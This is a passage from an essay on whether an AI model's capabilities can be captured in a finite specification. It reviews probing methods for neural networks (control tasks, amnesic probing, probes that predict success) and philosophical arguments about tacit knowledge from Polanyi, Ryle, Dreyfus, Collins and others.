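| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can memorise almost any tags it is given, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

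*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues against using the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The control task therefore doesn't much resemble language, and a probe that only memorises would do best on it.

Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat them by an average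 of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

### Removing what a probe reads

Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model does worse:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier example, this changes (3, 2) to (2.04, 2.72). Every line of code now gets the same score, so this probe can no longer tell faulty lines from sound ones. Another probe might still manage it, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the process until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They applied it to BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before they removed anything:

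| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property affected performance, though six is very few for estimating a correlation.

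The result is a little less clear-cut, partly because BERT could see the word it had to predict in these runs. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. For grammatical relations between words, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much, so that test provides little evidence about grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that two newer methods remove more of the chosen property and distort the rest less.

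A model that performs just as well after researchers remove some information from it may still have been using that information. Barez and colleagues point out that it could have a second copy or another way to reach the same answer.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with causal intervention in an image model that counts up to ten black shapes and makes no errors on its test images. The model computes an activation for each patch of the image and one for a summary token, which it uses to give its answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from these activations. To see which activations the model used, they copied an activation from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

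In the final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations into another run had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet copying could change the answer. For example, the researchers copied a shape's activation from a two-shape image into a run on an image containing only that shape, and the model answered 2 instead of 1. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

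The same patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but the study used only one small model and very simple pictures. "Unreadable" here means unreadable by a linear probe, and copying an activation moves everything in it, including information in a form that such a probe would miss. The study still shows that a list of probe readings could include information the model ignores and leave out information it relies on.

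Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch within a single probe. The probe separates true from false statements in the activations of Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the model has been told to answer falsely. Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down the probe's direction. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligns with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

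They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer switched between "true" and "false":

| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features chosen for alignment and for how active they are | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings did, but they changed the model's answers only half as often.

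The paper's title overstates its findings. Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use something that the probe detects. It would be a mistake to judge what matters from the probe's weights alone, without checking which features are active. The study covers one layer of one model, and its results also depend on how well the autoencoder's features match the network's own. The switches also don't amount to control over honesty, because in one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 switches went from "true" to "false" regardless of the correct answer.

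Models sometimes use the information that probes can read. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes can detect whether a model will call a software tool before it has written any reasoning, and that altering the activations at that point changes the decision. Researchers had to intervene to learn this, because a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), one probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of a model, so its accuracy didn't indicate where an intervention would work.

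### Predicting success before the model answers

A probe that predicts whether a model will succeed can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects, just as a barometer is useful although it doesn't cause the weather. This is the strongest argument for treating probes as evidence of capability.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, after each model had read a question but before it wrote anything. They trained difference-of-means probes on trivia questions to predict whether the coming answer would be right, and tested the probes on other subjects. One baseline predicted success from a numerical summary of the question's text, and another was the model's own stated confidence. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

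| Questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

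On trivia, the text of the question was usually a better predictor than the probes. The probes outperformed the text on subjects they hadn't been trained on, which suggests that the activations carry information about what this particular model knows and not only about which questions are hard. The largest model's stated confidence beat its probe on simple arithmetic, 0.91 to 0.84. On word problems, which take several steps of reasoning, the probes were close to chance.

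In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' activations to predict each model's success on mathematics and programming problems. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an AUROC of 0.80 when the most common of five answers counted as the model's answer. A predictor based on the words in the question reached 0.72, and one based on its length reached 0.66. On programming problems, the activations added less: the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91 depending on the model, while predictors based on the words alone scored between 0.64 and 0.86.

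Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probe's predictions to send each problem in a mathematics benchmark to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. But a probe trained on public problems may partly be detecting memorised answers, a concern that *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) raises about related work on the same benchmark.

### Longer reasoning

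The probes get worse as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

These figures are averages over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of those at high effort, so that part of the average depends on two failures. The decline is probably still real, because it also appears on a separate set of nearly 3,000 competition problems. On that set, the correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The small neural network's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11, although it seemed to recover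 at high effort in the table.

This is likely because success comes to depend more on what happens after the model has read the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found something similar using probes to predict a model's answer, right or wrong, before the model began reasoning. The probes did worst on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped the models most.

Bug repair can take dozens of steps, so a probe of the model's activations at the start is unlikely to reveal much about whether the attempt will succeed. Even with later activations, a probe that has only learned which bugs are hard will predict well across many bugs but can't tell which of two attempts at the same bug is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method for separating a task's difficulty from the failure of a particular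 attempt. The method takes a model's activations after one, three, five and ten turns, and measures how well a probe distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same task.

### One probe or many

A specification made of probes would be short if a single direction indicated that a model was about to succeed at any kind of task. The failure on word problems is evidence against such a direction, as are several studies of probes that detect whether an answer or statement is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others, although new probes trained on each of those sets worked well. On a fourth set, the original probes did worse than chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, while a new one reached 0.99. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) concludes that the models it tested have no universal direction for correctness.

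Probes transfer much better when they are trained on more varied data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on every kind of truth and falsehood in its collection did well on all of them, so poor transfer from one dataset doesn't prove that no general direction exists. But doing well on every kind in a collection doesn't show that a probe would work on kinds outside it, which a specification would require.

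### Where the labels come from

Every probe needs labelled examples, and someone has to decide what the labels mean. Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a mathematical answer as correct if it matched the official one. For bug repair, the obvious label is whether the code passes the project's tests. If the tests pass bad repairs, as July-only tests would for the scheduling program, the probe learns to predict those false successes too. Probes therefore can't replace tests or judges as the standard of competence, because their labels come from those tests or judges.

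Researchers also have to judge which properties to include. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on that choice. Instead of predicting properties from activations, it tries to reconstruct the activations from all the labelled properties together, which shows how much the labels leave out. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, the labels accounted for most of the variation, nearly all of it through the speaker's identity. Probes could still detect speech sounds in those layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. By this measure, a list of properties may be nearly complete for some layers of a narrowly trained network, but nobody has produced a complete list for a model that repairs software.

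Defenders of the enumerative view can reply that a probe may detect signs that nobody had listed, because the labels only mark which examples are successes and training finds what distinguishes them. In a study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt had asked for an answer. The researchers labelled these responses as wrong, like any other error, but the probe gave them lower scores than ordinary wrong answers. The probe therefore seems to have detected something like confidence, which the labels did not record.

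An experienced programmer could label a thousand repairs as good or bad without giving reasons. If a probe trained on her labels predicted her verdicts on new repairs, its weights would be a finite list that reproduced part of her judgement, including parts she couldn't put into words. That would be a success for the enumerative view, although the list would be thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers could try to split the probe's direction into named features, but Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that the features most aligned with it may not be the ones that matter. And when the model moved on to an unfamiliar kind of project, researchers could check whether the probe still agreed with the programmer only by asking her to judge some of the new repairs.

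## The argument that competence rests on tacit knowledge

A programmer who has labelled a thousand repairs as good or bad may still be unable to write down what she was looking for. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought most expert judgement is like this. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of medical students, whose textbooks list the symptoms of each disease. The lists are useless to students until they learn to apply them at the bedside, and practising doctors keep getting better at diagnosis in ways no book could have taught them.

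Polanyi later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", which opens his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that the slogan is only as clear as our idea of telling. It could mean that the programmer can't state her criteria when a colleague asks, or that no investigator could ever state them, however long they studied her. Only the second claim threatens the enumerative view, and most of the evidence supports the first.

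### From the parts to the whole

Someone feeling her way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against her palm. With practice she stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching the kerb. She still depends on the jerks but attends to the kerb. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, calls her awareness of the jerks subsidiary and her awareness of the kerb focal, and says that she attends *from* the jerks *to* the kerb. The kerb is what the jerks mean to her. Turkis (2025) stresses that for Polanyi such meanings generally lie at some distance from the sensations that carry them.

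Polanyi thought we recognise faces in the same way, by relying on their features while attending to the person, and that we usually can't say which features we relied on. He mentions that the British police kept a file of 550 facial features, such as chins and sets of eyes, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

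Skills have the same structure. A cyclist leaning at angle a while travelling at speed v can stay upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/a. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule, and most cyclists have never heard of it. Attending to the parts of a skill can even disrupt it. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing, and repeating "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound makes the word seem meaningless.

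### The performer and the judge

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi treats riding a bicycle and recognising a face as practical and intellectual forms of the same ability. People often use both forms together, as when a doctor taps a patient's chest and listens to the sound. But judging a performance that relies on tacit knowledge doesn't necessarily require tacit knowledge. Anyone can see whether a cyclist falls off, even though she can't say how she balances. Conversely, a cook might follow a complete recipe, and it could still take a trained palate to tell whether the sauce is good.

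Suppose a model finds the winter clock setting in the scheduling program and neither the model nor any researcher can explain how. This is a problem for a list of the model's internal features, which is supposed to describe how the model works, but not for a list of the bugs it can repair, as long as tests can show whether the repairs are good. Tacit knowledge is a problem for benchmarks and rubrics only if recognising a good repair requires knowledge that no one can state. The bicycle is therefore a poor example to use against benchmarks in defence of the joint-reading view, and medical diagnosis is a much better one.

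Polanyi thought that a novice comes to understand a master's skill by mentally combining the movements that the master combines in practice, and that chess players learn how a master thinks by replaying his games. This is plausible between people, but the same method could mislead people about a language model, because a programmer who retraces a model's bug fix will imagine how a person would have arrived at it, and the model may have done something quite different.

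Polanyi wouldn't have extended his account of other minds to machines, because he refused to attribute thought or feeling to a machine, however perfectly it reproduced the outward signs. But a capability in the sense used here requires only reliable success, so the question about judges would remain even if he were right about machine minds.

### The argument from joint meaning

Polanyi's account suggests this argument against lists:

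1. We recognise competence by relying on many particulars that we are not attending to.
2. Those particulars are signs of competence only through their joint bearing on the whole, and they lose that bearing when we attend to each by itself.
3. A list of criteria presents the particulars one at a time.
4. So a list of criteria leaves out what made the particulars signs of competence.

An experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary supports the claim that people rely on signs they can't report. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. People soon seemed to expect a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they couldn't identify which syllables these were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding for years but accepted it in 1960.

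But Lazarus and McCleary knew exactly which syllables they were, because they had chosen them. The experiment shows that a person can respond to something without being able to name it, and that somebody else can name it. A review of *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) asks why we should call this knowing rather than behaviour that follows a pattern. If it is a pattern, an observer can try to describe it from outside.

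Attention does destroy meaning for the pianist, but only temporarily. Polanyi accepts that studies of workers' movements can help in training, and that analysing a face's features deepens our understanding of it if we then look at the face as a whole again. The pianist can't analyse his playing while he plays, but he can analyse a recording the next day. Similarly, the programmer can judge a repair first and look for her reasons later.

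That leaves the claim that a list presents its entries one at a time. Polanyi makes a better point here, that a list of parts is never enough. Someone who has mastered every movement of a skill still has to learn to coordinate them. A full account would have to specify both the parts and the relations that make them a whole.

A defender of lists might answer that the relations can be listed too. Polanyi replies in *Tacit Knowing* that a complete account would turn the arts into mathematical operations and so destroy them as art. That may be a reason not to want a complete account, but it isn't evidence that one is impossible.

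Polanyi's discussion of a visual illusion is more persuasive. A boy and a man stand in opposite corners of a room that looks normal but is built crooked, and the boy looks taller than the man. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained illusions like this as unconscious reasoning, in this case from the premise that rooms are rectangular. Polanyi objects that "boys are shorter than men" is just as good a premise and leads to the conclusion that the room is crooked, so the premises alone can't explain why we see the room as normal. He thinks we do so because of the combined influence of the thousands of normal rooms we have seen, though we remember hardly any of them.

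This counts against a bare list of rules, but a weight is a number, and someone could add it to the list. If a person has met a hundred very tall boys for every crooked room, the odds favour the tall boy by 100 to 1. Polanyi mentions that people who have seen fewer rectangular rooms are less prone to the illusion, as an account with weights would predict.

### Two cues that mean nothing alone

Even when signs have to be read together, someone can sometimes write down how to read them. The scheduling program is a small example. Suppose half the meetings are in summer, and a careless repair makes the program add an hour to half of all meetings regardless of season.

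| Program added an hour? | Summer meeting? | Time shown |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Right |

The four cases are equally common. If you know only that the program added an hour, the chance of an error is still 50%. The same is true if you know only the season. If you know both, you know whether the time is wrong. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the time is wrong when exactly one of the two conditions holds.

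Giving each cue its own score won't work. Let A be 1 if the program added an hour and B be 1 if the meeting is in summer, with 0 otherwise, and suppose a checker reports an error whenever w₁A + w₂B + b is above zero. To match the table, the numbers must satisfy:

b ≤ 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe that reads only A and B would fail for the same reason.

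But "the time is wrong if exactly one of these holds" is a complete description in one line. The rule for fifty cues is just as short if the outcome depends on whether an odd number of them are present, even though there are about 10^15 combinations and knowing any forty-nine of the cues leaves the outcome completely open. So neither the need to read signs together nor the huge number of combinations makes a competence impossible to specify.

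Polanyi's own example of two photographs that merge into one solid image is similar. He is right that no instructions can make a person see the depth. But a computer can calculate it from how far a point shifts between the two pictures:

distance = (focal length × distance between the cameras) / shift

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 6 centimetres apart, and a point shifts by 20 pixels between their photographs, the point is 3 metres away. The shift can be found only by comparing the two photographs. Matching the points in one photograph to those in the other is the difficult part, and programmers have written methods for that too.

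Most possible ways of reading cues jointly have no short rule, although exclusive-or does. Fifty yes-or-no cues have 2^50 combinations, so there are 2^(2^50) ways to assign a yes-or-no verdict to each combination. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions of up to a million bits, which is roughly the length of a 20,000-word essay, so almost none of these patterns of verdicts can be specified in an essay of that length. A programmer's verdicts are surely far more regular than most of these patterns, or she couldn't have learned to make them from the few thousand repairs she has seen. How much more regular they are is an empirical question, and the dispute seems to depend on the answer.

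### Applying a criterion

Gilbert Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules intelligently or stupidly, since they have to pick a relevant one and fit it to the case. If consulting a rule intelligently required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any interpretation of a rule can itself be interpreted in several ways, so at some point people must simply follow the rule as they have learned to. Polanyi similarly argued that a driving manual is useless until the learner can connect its sentences with the pedals.

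Applied to evaluation, the argument runs:

1. A criterion yields a verdict only when someone applies it to a case.
2. Applying it well takes skill.
3. The criterion doesn't contain that skill, and any further criterion for applying it would need applying too.
4. So no finite list of criteria contains all the skill that judging requires.

One criterion might be that "the repair should remove the cause of the bug, not just the symptom". An evaluator might explain that a repair removes the cause if it would still work in other circumstances, but would then have to say which ones. It should certainly work in January, and perhaps also if the government abolishes summer time, but it needn't work on a planet with a 30-hour day. Each answer raises another question of the same kind.

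The argument's weak point is the claim that applying a criterion takes skill. Checking that a program displays 14:00 when it should takes none, and a computer does it thousands of times a second. Jerry Fodor (1968) answered Ryle in a similar way in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*. He imagined a little man in the head who looks up a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions. The little man doesn't need another little man in his own head if every instruction breaks down into steps so elementary that the nervous system carries them out without anyone having to understand them. On Fodor's view, a person can follow such rules without being able to state them, and those rules are her tacit knowledge.

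Fodor showed only that the regress doesn't rule out people tying their shoes this way, not that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against reading Ryle's argument as a case against inner representations. Ryle denied that an intelligent act needs a separate inner act of considering truths, which leaves open what goes on in the brain or in a network.

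The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a description of what a model can do needn't contain the skill required to read it. A musical score, for example, may specify every note even though a musician has to play it. The regress does show that a list of capabilities is complete only relative to a reader. A reader needs almost no skill to apply "passes this test", but must be a competent programmer to apply "removes the cause". If two evaluators with the same rubric disagree, whether adding another sentence helps depends on whether they already apply the words of that sentence in the same way.

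### Expert perception

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that computers programmed with rules would never match human experts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people become skilled. Beginners at chess follow rules about features anyone can pick out, such as how many points each piece is worth, while experts look at the board and see the move. In a test the brothers ran, the international master Julio Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master while playing at five seconds a move and adding up numbers he heard about once a second.

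Dreyfus's argument can be set out like this:

1. Experts usually see what to do without consciously applying rules.
2. So their competence doesn't consist in applying rules.
3. It consists in responding to the likeness between the present situation, taken as a whole, and a great many earlier ones.
4. No list of separately defined features and rules can reproduce that response.

Kaplan's games are good evidence that an expert can play well without deliberate calculation, at least in fast games. But strong players calculate and play better when they have more time, so their skill involves more than perception.

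Fodor would object to the move from "not consciously" to "not at all". Kaplan's sums occupied his conscious reasoning but left the rest of his brain free to work. Dreyfus answered that the rules experts state are beginners' rules, and a program that follows them plays like a beginner. That is a fair criticism of building a program from what experts say, but it doesn't apply to rules that no expert has ever stated.

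Responding to similarity can also be described. If each situation is represented as a list of numbers, a program can measure how similar two situations are by the distance between their lists, and can find the nearest of a million stored cases. The hard part is choosing numbers that put the right cases close together. Dreyfus would have said that the expertise lies in this choice, and until about 2010 the results from hand-chosen features largely supported that view.

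Chess provides evidence against the argument that competence must rest on tacit knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them by features its engineers had specified. It didn't see the board as Kasparov did, but it won reliably by following rules that people had written down, so a system needn't work the way an expert does to have the same capability.

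Dreyfus was more cautious about neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from supplied rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something like our bodies and needs. Language models can repair software without having bodies, so his doubt now looks mistaken, at least for programming.

### What could be written down

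The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from writing it down.

| Kind | Why it is tacit | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or don't realise that others lack it | A laboratory's unpublished tricks | Yes, with enough effort |
| Somatic | It lies in the workings of bodies and brains | Balancing on a bicycle | Scientists could in principle, though riders couldn't use the result |
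| Collective | It lies in the practices of a society | Using a language as its speakers do | Nobody knows how |

Knowledge that seems tacit is sometimes easy to state once someone studies the skill closely. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was struggling to build a machine that kneaded dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, one of its software developers, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The movement could be described in two words, "twisting stretch", although the engineers needed about a year to reproduce it, partly by adding ribs to the inside of the dough case.

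Much of what a programmer knows about a particular project is relational in Collins's sense. For example, everyone on the team may know never to touch a certain file in December, but nobody has written it down because nobody needed to. The programmer's ability to spot a suspicious line at a glance is somatic, if the brain counts as part of the body, and her sense of what users will find confusing is collective.

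Collective tacit knowledge is the best support for the joint-reading view, but language models complicate the argument. They have learned from text alone to use English much as its speakers do. Nobody wrote down the rules for them, so Collins may still be right that nobody knows how to, but what they learned is now stored as numbers in a file. Practices also change, so a description of what counted as clear code in 2010 would be a poor guide today, whether it was a rubric or a network's weights.

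### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, applies Polanyi's idea to language models using a proof by contradiction. Expert systems, which dominated AI in the 1980s, are programs that apply if-then rules their builders collected by interviewing experts.

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
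2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

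The meaning of "expert system" changes between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers any set of readable rules. The history behind step 4 concerns the systems that people built, which mostly had hundreds or thousands of rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had about 500. Even so, in a blind comparison in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, and none of the five Stanford faculty members they also rated scored above 62.5%. The failure of such systems to grow into general ones shows that a few thousand rules from interviews aren't enough, but it doesn't show what ten billion rules from another source could do.

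A set of rules can be exactly as strong as a given model. One such set has a rule for every possible text, in the form "if the text so far is this, give the next token these probabilities". Each rule would be readable, but there would be far too many to print. A much shorter set lists the model's arithmetic. A model with ten billion weights needs roughly twenty billion multiplications and additions to produce a token, and someone could print each as a line of instructions. A person who followed them would get the model's answers, including its bug repairs, after several centuries of work on each token. Both sets contradict step 4, because rules that reproduce a model's behaviour can't be weaker than the model.

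The old systems were weak because experts could state only part of what they knew, and the few rules they gave failed on cases nobody had foreseen. A set of rules copied from a trained network would avoid both problems, but nobody could understand it. Cheng could retreat to the claim that no set of rules short enough for a person to understand matches a language model, which is very probably true. But it doesn't follow that the unexplained part of what a model does is the same as the valuable part. Some valuable abilities, such as long addition, are fully explained, and some behavior that is so far unexplained, such as a model's habit of answering 42 to 1 × 21, has no value.

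Cheng's second argument is meant to show that the obstacle is one of principle. In an old Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox so skilfully that his knife never grows dull. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, and so on in a circle. Cheng thinks that discrete rules can't capture continuous variables that depend on each other in this way, and criticises Collins for treating bicycle riding as merely too fast for us to calculate.

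Yet mathematicians often write down relations between continuous quantities that depend on each other. If the best value of x is 1 + y/2 and the best value of y is 1 + x/2, then both are 2. Every planet pulls continuously on every other planet, and Newton's law of gravitation describes this in one line. The formula for balancing a bicycle also relates continuous quantities. Nobody has equations for Cook Ding's knife, but mutual dependence can't be the reason. A language model on a digital computer isn't strictly continuous anyway, because it works with numbers of limited precision.

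Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model couldn't explain itself. That theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a system from producing a full description of itself. Some short programs, for example, print their own code.

Cheng makes a stronger argument by citing a theorem from a 2025 paper on the limits of explainability. According to the theorem, any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about the model on some inputs, so no short account of everything a model does can be perfect. But a capability is only a small part of what a model does. Two models might repair the same bugs with entirely different variable names and comments, and a description of the capability can leave those differences out. An account that was wrong only about comments would still be a complete account of bug repair. The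 theorem doesn't establish whether such an account exists.

### Know-how as knowledge of facts

Intellectualists hold that a person's know-how consists entirely of facts she knows, so it is not a special kind of knowledge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge How*). Most philosophers since Ryle have disagreed. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 with an argument from grammar. Knowing where to find a bus means knowing, of some place, that you can find a bus there. "Knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form, so it should mean knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride.

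The obvious objection is that someone could watch a cyclist, know that this is a way to ride, and still be unable to ride. Stanley and Williamson answer that the rider has to know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means thinking of the way of riding as someone who can do it does. They compare the person who can't ride to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but doesn't realise they are his own. In one sense he knows the fact, but not in the form that would make him react.

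Critics suspect that this reintroduces the ability under another name. *Knowledge-How, Linguistic Intellectualism, and Ryle's Return* (Löwenstein, 2011) argues for restoring abilities to the account, and *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) describes Stanley and Williamson's proposal as highly contested.

Whether skill is knowledge of a fact may not matter much to the dispute about lists. Even if the programmer's skill is knowledge of a fact, the fact may be "*this* is a way to find bugs", where "this" refers to something she can only demonstrate, so nobody could put it on a list for a stranger to use. And if her skill isn't knowledge of a fact, an investigator might still describe it completely, as physicists have described balancing a bicycle.

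Trained networks provide a better reply to Polanyi than grammar does, because they reproduce judgements that nobody could state. Faces were his favourite example. In *FaceNet* (2015), the Google researchers Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. Two photographs, with numbers a and b, count as the same person if

Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² < t

where t is a fixed threshold. On a standard set of paired photographs, this was right 99.63% of the time. Deciding whether two pictures match is easier than picking one face out of a million, but it is the same kind of judgement, and a finite file of weights makes it. No witness and no police artist had to say which chins and eyes to look for.

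Some of Polanyi's followers have drawn the opposite conclusion about machines. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) argues that science depends on personal and tacit knowledge that nobody can turn into rules, and predicts that AI models built to advance research will therefore fail. AI models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Smith may be right that nobody can turn a scientist's judgement into rules, but was wrong to infer that no machine could acquire it, because a network can learn without anyone stating the rules first.

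This success supports the enumerative view less than it seems to, because FaceNet's 128 numbers don't stand for chins or eyes. A person who read them all would learn nothing about how to recognise a face. The network shows that a mechanism can reproduce this kind of judgement but, like a probe trained on the programmer's verdicts, it gives people no criteria they could read, discuss and apply.

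## Written criteria compared with overall judgement

With serious effort, people might still be able to write down most of the criteria behind expert judgement. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with the help of language models and measured how much of the judgement the written criteria did not capture.

The researchers gathered 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humour. People had made these judgements outside any study, for example when the maintainers of a software project accepted or rejected a code change, a jury picked the best papers at a conference, or Reddit users voted for a joke. The researchers used this material to define 42 prediction tasks, such as telling accepted conference papers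 from rejected ones.

### Three predictors of the same verdict

The researchers planned to compare three predictors for each task. The first consists of programs that compute something from the text, such as its length or, for some code changes, the result of running the project's tests. The second adds written criteria. One criterion for a mathematical proof is that its steps are airtight and it hides no assumptions. A language model scores the proof 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion, and a trained model combines the scores into a prediction. The third predictor is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, which the researchers trained directly on the texts and verdicts. It can respond to anything in a text, including things nobody has named.

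Language models also generated many of the criteria. The researchers gave a model texts with their verdicts and had it list ways the winners might differ from the other texts. They then gave it the texts that its criteria had misjudged and had it list more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

The researchers scored each predictor by its AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5, so Spangher and colleagues count only what lies above that:

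share captured by written criteria = (AUROC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUROC of trained model − 0.5)

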